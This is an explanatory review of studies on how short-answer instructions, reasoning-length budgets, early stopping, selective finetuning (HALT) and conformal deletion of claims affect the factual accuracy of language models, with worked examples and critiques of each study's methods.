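The December 2025 post does not report a conciseness test, so it leaves open whether brevity instructions also weaken reasoning models. It reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resist hallucination little or no better than predecessors such as GPT-4o. Results with tools also hardly changed, except for Google's Gemini models, which improved from a low starting point. A model's popularity in head-to-head comparisons had almost no link with its resistance to misinformation, which leads Berenstein to suggest that people may prefer models that do not contradict them. The post is inconsistent on misinformation, which it elsewhere lists among the areas where more capable models are safer.

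### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could put the same false-premise questions to a model with a plain request for a few words, then change one thing at a time. They would score only the short answer itself, ignoring any working or explanation around it. The three explanations predict different results:

| Change to the prompt | If rebuttals need room | If brevity implies an answer | If the model needs text before it answers |
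|---|---|---|---|
| Add "if the question assumes something false, say so" | Little change | More rebuttals | Little change |
| Ask for a full explanation after the short answer | More rebuttals | Little change | Little change |
| Let the model write private notes before the short answer | Little change | Little change | More rebuttals |

The added sentence about false assumptions would also remind the model to look for them. The researchers would therefore also need to add it to a neutral prompt and see whether it helps short answers more than long ones. The explanations could all be partly true, and then each change would recover some of the lost rebuttals. Ordinary factual questions would make a useful control. Le Jeune and colleagues applied their concise prompts to such questions too, but their significance tests cover only the misinformation questions.

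No published study appears to have run this experiment, and nobody seems to have independently replicated Giskard's conciseness test. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the format and length of the prompt rather than the length of the reply, and found that five models agreed with a stated false premise in at most 8.3% of replies under any condition. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how models respond to factual errors, but its study with human readers deliberately excluded extremely short and extremely long replies.

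### Why short biographies can still be more accurate

GovTech's *Do requests for short answers make AI chatbots hallucinate more?* concludes that they do. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's shorter biographies were more accurate per statement. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things in different tasks.

Shortening a reply to a question built on a false premise can remove the correction while the premise stays in the question. In Phare, the question has already fixed the subject, and each reply passes or fails as a whole. A model writing a biography, by contrast, chooses which facts to include, and each claim counts separately.

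Suppose a user asks why Harriet Penrow left Edinburgh, where she never trained. The answer "To find work" is short but false. A longer reply might correct the mistake and add nine facts about her life, one of them wrong. Both replies contain one false statement, but only the longer one rejects the premise. If the user asks only for an account of her life, the model can leave Edinburgh out, and a shorter reply may well be more reliable.

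The weakness matters more in practice when users ask such questions often. If one question in twenty had a false premise, and brevity lowered a model's score on those by the full 20 points, the model would accept one more falsehood per hundred questions. A service where users often arrive with rumours or mistaken beliefs would do worse.

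## Limiting the reasoning and limiting the visible answer

A word limit can also affect how well a model reasons, depending on where it does its reasoning. In one problem from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school arithmetic problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to work out how much she makes a day.

A model with no separate reasoning stage works through the problem in its reply. Once it has written "16 − 3 − 4 = 9", it can use the 9 in the next step. If the prompt asks for the number alone, the model has to get from the question to 18 without writing any steps. It might manage that here, but probably not on a problem with ten steps. A reasoning model shows the user the same "$18", but it writes the steps before its visible reply, so the instruction may remove only the explanation.

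### A brevity test on 115 problems

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, by MD Azizul Hakim, makes the boldest claim for brief replies. Hakim gave 1,485 problems from five benchmarks to 31 models ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion by an average of 28.4 percentage points. Hakim then tested three small and four large models on these 115 problems with the original prompt, a prompt for a brief reply (under 50 words for arithmetic) and a prompt for the answer alone.

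| Prompt | Large models correct | Small models correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.2% | 84.4% | 44.2 points |
| Brief reply | 66.5% | 81.3% | 14.8 points |
| Answer only | 61.7% | 69.5% | 7.8 points |

The large models gained 26.3 points when told to be brief. Answer-only prompts further narrowed the gap between the small and large models, but only because the small models lost about 12 points and the large ones about five. Including some working in the reply evidently helped both groups.

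Hakim concludes that large models elaborate too much, which leads to errors. On GSM8K and a set of science questions, the large models overtook the small ones, though these reversals rest on 13 and 11 problems. But on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the gap did not narrow (23.5 points before, 24.3 after).

### What else could explain the gain

Part of the gain may be regression to the mean. Hakim picked these problems because the large models did badly on them, and some of those failures were probably slips. The models always chose the most probable next token, so repeating the original prompt should repeat a slip, while any new wording might avoid it. The experiment did not include a prompt with an irrelevant change, which would have shown how much of the gain arises this way. Large models average 78.7% on the problems that the paper calls normal, so their scores on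 the selected problems had plenty of room to rise. The small models' scores should have fallen, since the problems were also picked because small models did well on them. They fell only 3.1 points with the brief prompt, so luck is probably not the whole explanation.

The prompts also differed in more than length. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, which supplied 68 of the 115 problems, the brief prompt asked for "just the letter and ONE sentence explanation", while the original prompt never asked for a letter. The scoring program marked wrong any reply in which it could not find a choice, so a large model that explained the right answer in words could have gained a mark just by adding the letter. Hakim checked 200 random replies and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. This suggests that scoring was accurate across the benchmarks as a whole, but misread replies would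 tend to be concentrated among problems selected because large models failed them.

The BoolQ comparison is close to meaningless because the original prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", while the "brief" one allowed ten words and asked for a reason. The brief prompt therefore invited more text, which weakens Hakim's interpretation of the flat result as a sign that reading comprehension needs elaboration.

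The main significance test covers only 96 of the 115 problems, described as those with sufficient data. Two of the four "large" models in the brevity test have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Hakim calls the two-thirds reduction in the gap an upper bound because the large models chosen for the test had an unusually wide gap to begin with.

Even at face value, a gain of 26.3 points on 7.7% of problems adds only about two points to the whole benchmark if nothing else changes. Hakim did not try the brief prompts on the other 1,370 problems, where an average loss of 2.2 points would cancel the gain. The experiment gives some reason to try brief replies with large models that have no reasoning stage, but it is weak evidence that brevity makes them more accurate in general.

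### Where more reasoning helps

Reasoning models allow a cleaner test because researchers can vary the length of the reasoning without changing the form of the answer. In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) tested two open 32-billion-parameter models on 30 hard problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with reasoning budgets of 500 to 8,000 tokens. If a model began to stop early, they inserted "Wait" to keep it going. When the budget ran out, they ended the reasoning and made the model answer.

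When the models had to answer every problem, accuracy rose with the reasoning budget. The researchers also let the models decline, counting a reply only if the model had assigned its answer a probability above a threshold. With a high threshold and a small budget, the models answered few or no problems. More reasoning raised their average confidence in correct answers, so more of those answers passed the threshold. But accuracy on the answered problems sometimes fell, because the models were attempting harder ones.

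Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores r, which is negative. An answer with probability p of being right is worth giving if

p + r(1 − p) > 0, or p > −r / (1 − r).

If an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains (r = −1), the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, but if an error loses 20 times as many, it should answer only when it is more than 95% sure. Jurayj and colleagues found that a confidence threshold of 0.95 greatly improved both models' scores at r = −1, compared with answering every question. This is encouraging for mathematics, though the test had only 30 problems, so a single answer changes accuracy by more than three percentage points.

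### Facts the model does not have

More reasoning is less useful when the model lacks a fact. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models factual questions from three benchmarks, without web access, and varied the reasoning effort or budget. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to write "I don't know".

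Accuracy barely changed for most of the models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as much reasoning at high effort as at low effort and scored about the same. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points in GPT-5, 12 in o3-mini, more than 15 in GPT-5 mini and 25 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

These increases came mainly from higher coverage, the share of questions a model attempts. The share of all questions answered wrongly is coverage multiplied by the error rate among attempted questions. In gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors on SimpleQA were answers to questions the model had declined at low effort. Two models made fewer errors at higher effort. In one of them, Grok-3 mini, 93% of the errors that disappeared became abstentions rather than correct answers.

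One of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning traces shows how a model can become confident in a wrong guess. The question concerned recognition by an AI society called AAAI. At low effort, the model gave up. At high effort, it began with "maybe in 2005", made up supporting details about a CV and a list of fellows, and wrongly concluded "I am fairly sure it's 2005". Zhao and colleagues see confirmation bias in such traces. They also report that wrong answers first appear earlier at high effort, 17% of the way through the reasoning instead of 46%. But if the reasoning is eight times as long, 17% of it is about three times as many tokens as 46% of the shorter reasoning, so the wrong answer probably appears later in absolute terms.

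They also give a mathematical reason why accuracy stalls. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, M the trained model, T everything the model writes and R its final answer. Mutual information, I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Without outside sources, T comes only from the model and R comes only from T, so

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; M | c).

Reasoning can rework what training left in the model but cannot add to it. If there are m equally likely candidate answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate:

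P(R ≠ A | c) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M | c) + log 2) / log m.

If a model had learned nothing about Harriet Penrow's birthday, then *I* would be 0 and *m* would be 365, and the model would be wrong at least 88% of the time however long it reasoned. The bound is loose, since a blind guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time. The formula counts "I don't know" as an error, so it limits accuracy but doesn't predict whether the model will guess or abstain, which only the experiments can show.

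A search tool removes this limit. On a benchmark of hard-to-find information, GPT-5 mini with search improved from 41.2% to 53.0% correct as its reasoning grew longer, and its rate of wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the rate of wrong answers by more than ten percentage points.

Lower effort may therefore be a reasonable way to reduce confident errors when some models answer factual questions from memory, but setting it too low can hurt performance. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because they often could not finish reasoning within the smaller budget. GPT-5 also gained a few points between low and medium effort on questions that required combining several facts.

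### Overthinking

Longer reasoning can also make a model answer incorrectly when it would otherwise have been right. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) includes tasks built to find such cases. In one, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 answered nearly every question correctly with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% with long reasoning.

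DeepSeek R1 fell much further, from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements. That figure compares the shortest and longest of five sampled replies to each question, so it may partly reflect the link between longer replies and uncertainty. R1 did not show this drop when prompted to use particular reasoning budgets. Opus 4 declined under both methods, so its results are better evidence that the extra reasoning did harm.

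In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Opus 4 reasoned longer, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K, so their tasks show that overthinking happens but not how common it is.

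*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested reasoning budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens and found that, beyond about 7,000, answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This happened at smaller budgets on easier problems. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports that larger budgets generally helped, but that one model lost a previously correct answer on 25.8% of the items in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. That percentage includes every item with a loss at any higher budget, and a model that was guessing would produce some losses by chance. Loss rates fell but remained substantial when the researchers excluded runs that the budget had cut off.

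These results are also hard to apply to a developer's settings because *When More Thinking Hurts* lengthened the reasoning by adding "Wait", as Jurayj and colleagues did. The word itself may imply a mistake and prompt the model to abandon a good answer. Forcing a model to continue past its own stopping point is also different from letting it stop on its own, so the 7,000-token figure is a poor guide to where to set a budget. The best length also seems to depend on the model. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which the best length shrank as models became more capable, so a budget tuned on one model may well be too large for its successor.

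### Questions with no answer

If the duck problem were reduced to its final question, "How much in dollars does she make every day at the farmers' market?", a good reply would ask for the missing numbers or decline to answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with ordinary versions of the same models. The test mixed answerable and unanswerable questions and warned the models that information might be missing. Relative to how well they answered, the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining. They also wrote at least as much on the unanswerable questions as on the answerable ones.

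Yet the models' reasoning usually identified the missing information within about its first quarter and then continued. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained several small models with a reward that penalised reasoning past the point where it had established whether anything crucial was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models kept their ability to answer. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the gain might be smaller on other benchmarks.

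Simply turning reasoning up or down has less predictable effects. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 13 models on unanswerable questions with reasoning on and off. When the models also received retrieved documents, reasoning raised the rate of correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points in six models of Alibaba's Qwen3 family and lowered it by the same amount in the other seven models, so the average effect across all 13 was close to zero. Without documents, reasoning changed 372 abstentions into denials of the question's premise and only 51 denials into abstentions. Unlike "I don't know", a denial makes a claim that can be confidently wrong.

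*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested how agents respond when asked to fix a software bug that does not exist. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect, which suggests the agent needed to be told that doing nothing was acceptable.

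### Stopping at signs of doubt

If models' reasoning identifies missing information early but they keep generating, software could detect this and stop them. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 open reasoning models in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*. They first compared the models' reasoning on 200 GSM8K problems with and without their stories, and picked out 102 phrases that signalled trouble, such as "missing information" and "cannot determine".

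Models use such phrases on answerable questions too, so the software needs a threshold. One of the two rules, Maxwise, checks the reasoning every 250 tokens and divides the number of doubt phrases so far by the number of tokens so far. The researchers recorded the highest value this ratio reached on each of 200 answerable questions. The rule uses the 191st of these values, in ascending order, as its threshold, so that it wrongly stops the model on at most 5% of answerable questions. This limit is guaranteed only if new questions resemble the 200. The other rule, Renewal, stops the model when doubt phrases arrive much faster than they do on answerable questions.

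Xie and colleagues also tried a plain length limit, which they set using the same 200 problems. The table gives the share of questions on which each method stopped the reasoning, averaged over the models. GSM-MC and UMWP are school arithmetic, while MiP and MMLU contain more advanced mathematics.

| Benchmark | Length limit, answerable | Length limit, unanswerable | Maxwise, answerable | Maxwise, unanswerable |
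|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 4.5% | 32.2% | 5.4% | 70.9% |
| UMWP | 0.6% | 8.6% | 5.5% | 48.7% |
| MiP | 20.7% | 61.5% | 3.2% | 73.4% |
| MMLU | 12.9% | 39.9% | 2.6% | 75.3% |

The length limit failed because answerable problems need very different amounts of reasoning. A limit set using school arithmetic problems interrupted a fifth of the answerable problems in MiP but almost never triggered on UMWP, where the reasoning was short. Maxwise did better on unanswerable questions in every benchmark and used 41% to 70% fewer tokens on them. Renewal stopped slightly fewer unanswerable questions but made fewer mistakes on answerable ones. Without intervention, the models abstained on fewer than 9% of the unanswerable questions in any benchmark. Prompts telling them to answer only if confident, or to criticise the question, never raised that above 16%.

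These abstention rates are not quite comparable with the stopping rates, because after the reasoning is stopped, the software still has to decline or ask for the missing information, and the study did not test how well that works. The rules also require the text of the reasoning, which many commercial providers hide from developers, although the providers could run such rules themselves. The phrases came from questions with missing information. A model that confidently misremembers where Penrow trained may never write "cannot determine", so the method would probably miss many errors of that kind.

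### After the reasoning or in place of it

Developers can often shorten visible replies without limiting the reasoning. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning models use most of their tokens for reasoning and very few for the final solution. Asking one for a shorter visible reply therefore saves the user reading time but doesn't save much computing.

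When a model's reasoning uses too many tokens, the way a developer shortens it can affect accuracy. Liao and colleagues stopped models partway through their reasoning and had them answer at once. On five sets of mathematics and science problems, this was at least as accurate as ordinary runs with the same token limit. Part of the advantage probably comes from avoiding the empty replies that a hard cap can cause, so a budget that leaves room for an answer is safer.

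For a model without a reasoning stage, the equivalent is to let it work through the problem in its reply and have the software display only the last line. The user still sees "$18", but the model can write down the 9 first. Asking for the number alone saves tokens but prevents this intermediate step, so it is a poor choice for problems with several steps.

Letting a model reason freely does not make every short reply safe. Giskard's second benchmark found no statistical advantage for reasoning models on subtle false premises, and on obscure facts the extra reasoning can produce a more confident guess. A short reply can also leave out doubts that the model wrote in its reasoning, such as gpt-oss-20b's "maybe in 2005". Developers who keep the reasoning hidden could ask for the answer plus a few words on anything uncertain, which would keep the reply short.

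## Stopping where the model's knowledge runs out

Xie and colleagues got better results by stopping a model's reasoning at signs of doubt than by stopping it at a fixed length. Developers can try the same with the visible answer. A model may have forty reliable facts about Marie Curie and only six about Harriet Penrow. A 50-word limit cuts accurate material about Curie and may still allow more text about Penrow than the model can get right.

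The alternative is partial abstention, but that requires finding out, claim by claim, what the model can get right.

### Measuring where a biography goes wrong

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, tested whether biographies tend to start with true facts and then turn mostly false, a change they call semantic drift. They had Llama 2 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, write about 500 people. A program split each text into atomic facts and labelled each fact s = 1 if Wikipedia supported it and s = 0 if not. For a text of N facts, the drift score is

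SD = max over k of ½ × [ (s₁ + … + s_k) / k + ((1 − s_{k+1}) + … + (1 − s_N)) / (N − k) ]

The first fraction is the share of facts up to position k that are true, and the second is the share of facts after k that are false. The drift point is the k with the highest value. The parameter m rules out splits with fewer than m facts on either side.

Suppose a biography of Penrow has ten facts, in this order: true, false, true, true, true, false, false, false, true, false. A split after the fifth fact has four true facts out of five before it and four false facts out of five after it, so it scores ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. No other split scores higher. Stopping there would raise precision from 50% to 80% and lose one true fact, the ninth.

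Llama 2's biographies averaged 0.78, and those of six other models, including GPT-4, averaged between 0.77 and 0.79. Spataru and colleagues consider this very high, but the score takes the best of all the splits, so even facts in random order usually get well over 0.5. For example, in a biography with 21 true facts out of 47, which is roughly typical here, if the first fact is true, a split straight after it already scores ½ × (1 + 26/46) = 0.78.

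Their shuffling test is better evidence. They took the biographies that scored at least 0.75, about 40% of the total, and shuffled each one's labels 1,000 times. On average, fewer than 2% of the shuffles scored as high as the original, so a large minority of the biographies did start well and get worse. In 37% of all biographies, the drift point came in the first tenth of the facts.

### Ending the text early

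Ending a text at the point where it starts to go wrong should make it more accurate. Spataru and colleagues compared stopping exactly at the drift point, which is ideal but requires an answer key, with two rules that software could apply without one. The first ends the text as soon as the end-of-sequence token (EOS) is among the model's five or ten most probable next tokens. The second has the model write three more versions of the biography and measures how much each sentence disagrees with them. Facts the model has learned well should appear in most versions, while guesses should vary. This rule ends the text just before the first sentence whose disagreement exceeds the opening sentence's by a set percentage.

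| Rule | Facts per biography | Precision | Correct facts kept | False facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 43.9 | 44.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Ideal stop | 10.0 | 81.7% | 41.8% | 92.5% |
| EOS in top 5 | 14.5 | 58.0% | 42.7% | 75.1% |
| EOS in top 10 | 5.4 | 70.3% | 18.9% | 93.6% |
| Disagreement up 70% | 17.7 | 64.8% | 58.4% | 74.4% |
| Disagreement up 50% | 13.4 | 67.6% | 46.3% | 82.2% |
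| Disagreement up 30% | 9.7 | 70.2% | 34.7% | 88.2% |

Both rules can reach about 70% precision, but at that level the disagreement rule keeps 34.7% of the correct facts and the EOS rule only 18.9%. The EOS rule reaches that precision mostly by keeping the text short. EOS tends to become likely after any full stop, so finding it among the top ten tokens is weak evidence that the model has run out of reliable facts. Comparing versions gives a better signal, so the disagreement rule can let the text continue for longer at the same precision. When both rules produce 13 or 14 facts per biography, the disagreement rule's precision is nearly ten points higher.

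The EOS rule's one advantage is that its biographies contain fewer false facts, about 1.6 each against 2.9 under the disagreement rule, because they are little more than half as long. The four extra facts in the longer biographies are only about 70% correct, so a reader for whom a single error would be harmful might prefer the shorter ones.

Even the ideal stopping point loses 58% of the correct facts, because stopping keeps only the beginning of a text and true facts also occur later. Spataru and colleagues also used the same signal without stopping early, by generating five candidates for each sentence and choosing the one that agreed best with the others. Precision rose from 44.6% to 53.3% and the biographies still had 40 facts, so part of the benefit comes from the signal rather than from saying less.

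In a stricter test, the researchers deleted the first sentence whose disagreement exceeded a fixed threshold and everything after it, even if that was the opening sentence. At one threshold, precision reached 88.7%, but 272 of the 500 people got no biography.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to newer models. The Llama 2 baseline kept writing until it reached its token limit, and some texts got stuck in loops. One wrongly described Queen Suthida of Thailand as a former Miss Thailand, Miss Universe and Miss World. Because there were so many errors to remove, the 30% disagreement rule lost only about 0.6 correct facts for each false one it avoided. GPT-4o's later text was still mostly accurate, so shortening its biographies in Zhao and colleagues' experiment removed eight or nine correct facts for each error. The two studies checked facts differently, so this comparison is rough.

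Results beyond biographies were also mixed. On 5,000 general Wikipedia topics, the top-five EOS rule cut Llama 2's texts from 223 tokens to 60. It raised two of four measures of agreement with the real article and lowered the other two. The disagreement rule produced the same pattern, with smaller changes.

### Training a model to leave things out

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes a way to build the decision into the model, so that no extra software has to watch the text. The researchers, from Oxford, Meta and elsewhere, made training examples out of the model's own drafts:

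1. The model, before any finetuning, drafts an answer to a prompt after seeing four sample answers.
2. Software splits the draft into fragments. These are atomic facts in a biography, sentences in a medical answer, steps in a mathematical solution and lines in a computer program.
3. A larger model, Llama 3 405B, checks the fragments against a correct solution or the person's Wikipedia article.
4. In a biography, software deletes the false fragments. In the other subjects, where each fragment builds on the ones before, it replaces the first error and everything after it with "Unsure from here".

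The researchers then finetune the model on the edited drafts. If a draft for the duck problem correctly worked out "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" but then multiplied by the wrong price, the training example would end after the 9 with "Unsure from here". In a biography of Penrow, the claim about Edinburgh would disappear, which makes the biography more accurate but gives the reader no sign that anything was left out.

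Training starts from the model's own drafts because finetuning mostly teaches a model to use what it has already learned. Ordinary finetuning uses complete reference answers, which can contain facts the model never learned and so encourage it to guess. Yue and colleagues made a similar diagnosis for image captions.

A threshold, α, controls how cautious the model becomes. The researchers sample N drafts for each prompt, rank them from least to most accurate and remove the errors from the draft at rank ⌈αN⌉. A low α selects a poor draft. Little of it remains after the errors are removed, so the model learns to say less. For Daniel the Stylite, a fifth-century saint, the example at α = 0.4 contains only the date of his death. At 0.6 it also includes his approximate birth year and the fact that he was a Christian saint, and at 0.8 it adds his feast day.

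At the most cautious setting, a Llama 3 70B model trained on all four subjects averaged 87% correctness, compared with 51% after ordinary finetuning. Correctness here means the share of fragments in an answer that are factually correct. The paper gives three different figures for the cautious model's completeness: 53% of the ordinary model's in the abstract, 51% in the introduction, and an average of 25% in the results section. The abstract and the results section agree if the ordinary model's completeness was about 47%. In that case, the cautious model supplied about a quarter of what a full answer needed, roughly half as much as the ordinary model.

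The gain in correctness is large, but the same Llama 3 405B checker prepared the training examples and graded the results, so a model could partly learn to produce whatever the checker tends to accept. Compared with human labels, the checker misjudged an average of only 0.27 of 9.6 facts per biography, but 1.14 of 7.9 lines per program.

### Is shortness enough?

HALT's answers are both shorter and more selective, so the results above cannot separate the two effects. The RandomTrim baseline separates them by removing the last n fragments of a response, whatever they contain. It draws n from a Poisson distribution set so that the average length matches HALT's. This is close to a length limit applied regardless of what the model knows, though RandomTrim cuts only between fragments, never mid-sentence.

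The published comparison uses F1, which combines correctness and completeness. If an answer has c correct fragments out of g given, and a full answer needs d, then correctness is c/g, completeness is c/d, and

F1 = 2c / (g + d).

These are the results for Llama 3 70B, with one model trained per subject. The second column gives the share of correct fragments in the model's drafts before finetuning.

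| Subject | Drafts correct | F1, ordinary finetuning | F1, RandomTrim | F1, HALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 31% | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | 54% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Medicine | 84% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Coding | 59% | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Since d is the same for both methods and g is about the same, the ratio of their F1 scores is roughly the ratio of correct fragments. In biographies, HALT's answers contained nearly three times as many correct fragments as trimmed answers of the same average length. HALT's correctness cannot exceed 100%, so by this estimate RandomTrim's was at most about 36%, only slightly above the 31% of the full drafts. The estimate is rough because the lengths match only on average, but it suggests that for little-known people, who make up this dataset, shortening answers alone improves accuracy very little, and the choice of what to leave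 out matters far more.

The results differ in the other subjects. In medicine, most of the model's statements were already correct, so HALT had little to remove and blind trimming did just as well. In mathematics and coding, the gaps between the two methods are no bigger than the stated margins of error. Trimming from the end suits these subjects because the checker counts every step after the first mistake as wrong, so the errors always come last. Smaller models gained more from choosing what to remove, at least in mathematics, where Llama 3 8B scored 0.35 with HALT and 0.08 with RandomTrim.

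F1 penalises missing fragments, so it is a poor guide for a user who cares only about avoiding errors. Ordinary finetuning matched or beat HALT on F1 in mathematics and coding, even though HALT is designed to be more correct. The baseline does show that biographies cut to the same length can differ greatly depending on whether the cuts take account of what the model knows.

In mathematics, medicine and coding, a variant called Add-On HALT trains the model to mark the first error and everything after it as uncertain instead of deleting them. The unmarked parts were about as reliable as ordinary HALT answers, and the full responses were about as complete as those after ordinary finetuning. Users can still see the doubtful steps, which is useful for a programmer who can test them.

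An automatic judge also compared HALT's answers, at a middle setting, with the base model's. Excluding ties, it preferred HALT's in 66% of biographies, where omitting a doubtful award does less harm than omitting the end of a proof. In the other three subjects, the figure was only 42% to 45%.

### Deleting claims with a guarantee

HALT raises average accuracy but does not guarantee any particular error rate. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) aimed to guarantee that the whole edited answer has at least a chosen probability, 1 − α, of containing no false claims. (This α is an error rate, unrelated to HALT's threshold.) They adapted their method from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases with known answers to set a cutoff.

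The software splits an answer into claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a cutoff. One way to score a claim is to sample five more answers and count how many support it. Suppose the false claim that Penrow trained in Edinburgh appears in two of the five extra answers, the claim that she won a gold medal in three, and every other claim in four or five. A cutoff of three is then the lowest safe one for this prompt, because it removes the Edinburgh claim and keeps the rest.

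To set one cutoff for future prompts, the researchers find the lowest safe cutoff for each of n checked prompts, sort these in ascending order and take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. With nine prompts and α = 0.2, that is the eighth. If a new prompt comes from the same source as the nine, its own lowest safe cutoff is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places among them, so the eighth value has an 8 in 10 chance of being high enough. This guarantee holds for any model and any quality of scores, but if the scores are bad, the cutoff must rise until it removes many true claims along with the confident errors. A cutoff of four, for example, would remove the claim about Penrow's medal.

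Mohri and Hashimoto applied this to GPT-4, using 50 prompts from each of three datasets and checking the labels by hand. Only 25% to 30% of GPT-4's biographies had no false claims. Removing about half of the claims raised this to about 80%. On real Google search questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points, and in mathematics removing a tenth had a similar effect. In one problem, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, and got the middle term wrong. The edited answer simplified the other two terms and left i⁻²⁵ for the reader to work out.

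Deleting a claim causes trouble when later steps depend on it. If the software removed "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" from the duck problem, "9 × 2 = 18" would have no basis. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to this case by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

The guarantee is also an average over prompts, so it can be much weaker for some topics. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), using 300 texts in each of eight categories and a target of 80%. With a single cutoff for Google's Gemma 3 12B, 87.7% of the edited texts about films were free of errors, but only 65.1% of those about artworks were. The researchers then trained a small network to estimate from the prompt how strict the cutoff should be,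 which brought every category to between 77.7% and 81.4%.

To meet the guarantee, the software still had to delete 80.7% of Gemma's correct claims and 82.0% of Mistral 7B's, leaving about 4.8 and 3.7 claims per prompt. Judging by the score of a random baseline, about 19% of Mistral's claims were false before deletion. Given the overall deletion rate, the software must have removed roughly 94% of the false claims along with 82% of the true ones. The software was therefore not very selective, and much of the accuracy came from deleting most of each answer. These are small models, and their confidence scores came from token probabilities instead of repeated answers, so a stronger model would probably lose fewer correct claims.

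### Making a claim vaguer or stronger

A model can make a doubtful claim safe by making it less specific instead of deleting it. Penrow trained in London, so "She trained in Britain" is true even though "She trained in Edinburgh" is false. Mohri and Hashimoto's theory allows for this, although their software only deletes claims. The vaguer claim keeps some information but is about as long as the specific one, so a length limit doesn't encourage the model to use it.

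Answers that stop where the source material runs out can contain fewer unsupported claims. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models reference material and a three-part question. The material often covered only one or two of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. When Mohammadi told the models to answer only from the material and to say where it did not cover a part, the rates fell to zero for Haiku and 6% for Llama, but Llama also began to withhold 7% of the answers it could have given.

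Most of the remaining errors were overstatements. The material said that many job sites prohibit bots, and a model asked about them answered "No". Where most courses required a test score of 6.5, a model gave 6.5 as the score needed. These errors often came from compressing a qualified statement into a yes or no, which a brevity instruction encourages, though Mohammadi did not vary the length of the answers. The errors were also hard to count because the results depended on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged an added or overstated claim in 2% and 8% of the covered parts, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged one in 17% and 19%.

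This was a pilot. Mohammadi wrote all 30 cases and also labelled the samples used to check the judges. The instruction made such a large difference that the effect probably isn't an artefact. But the models could see where the supplied material ended. A model answering from memory has no such visible boundary, so an instruction to stay within what it knows is much harder to follow.

### What a deployed chatbot may lack

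The methods make different demands on whoever runs the chatbot:

| Method | Needed in advance | Needed for each reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ending when EOS is likely | A threshold tuned to the model | Token probabilities |
| Ending when versions disagree | A threshold tuned to the model | Three extra versions and a program to compare them |
| HALT | Checked answers and the ability to retrain the model | Nothing extra |
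| Conformal deletion | Checked answers to prompts like those users will send | A program to split and edit claims, and extra answers or token probabilities |
| Instruction to stay within supplied material | Nothing | Accurate reference material |

Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. Spataru and colleagues estimate that their disagreement rule took six to nine times as much as writing the biography once. Conformal deletion also needs the complete answer before it can remove anything, so the user could not watch the reply appear word by word.

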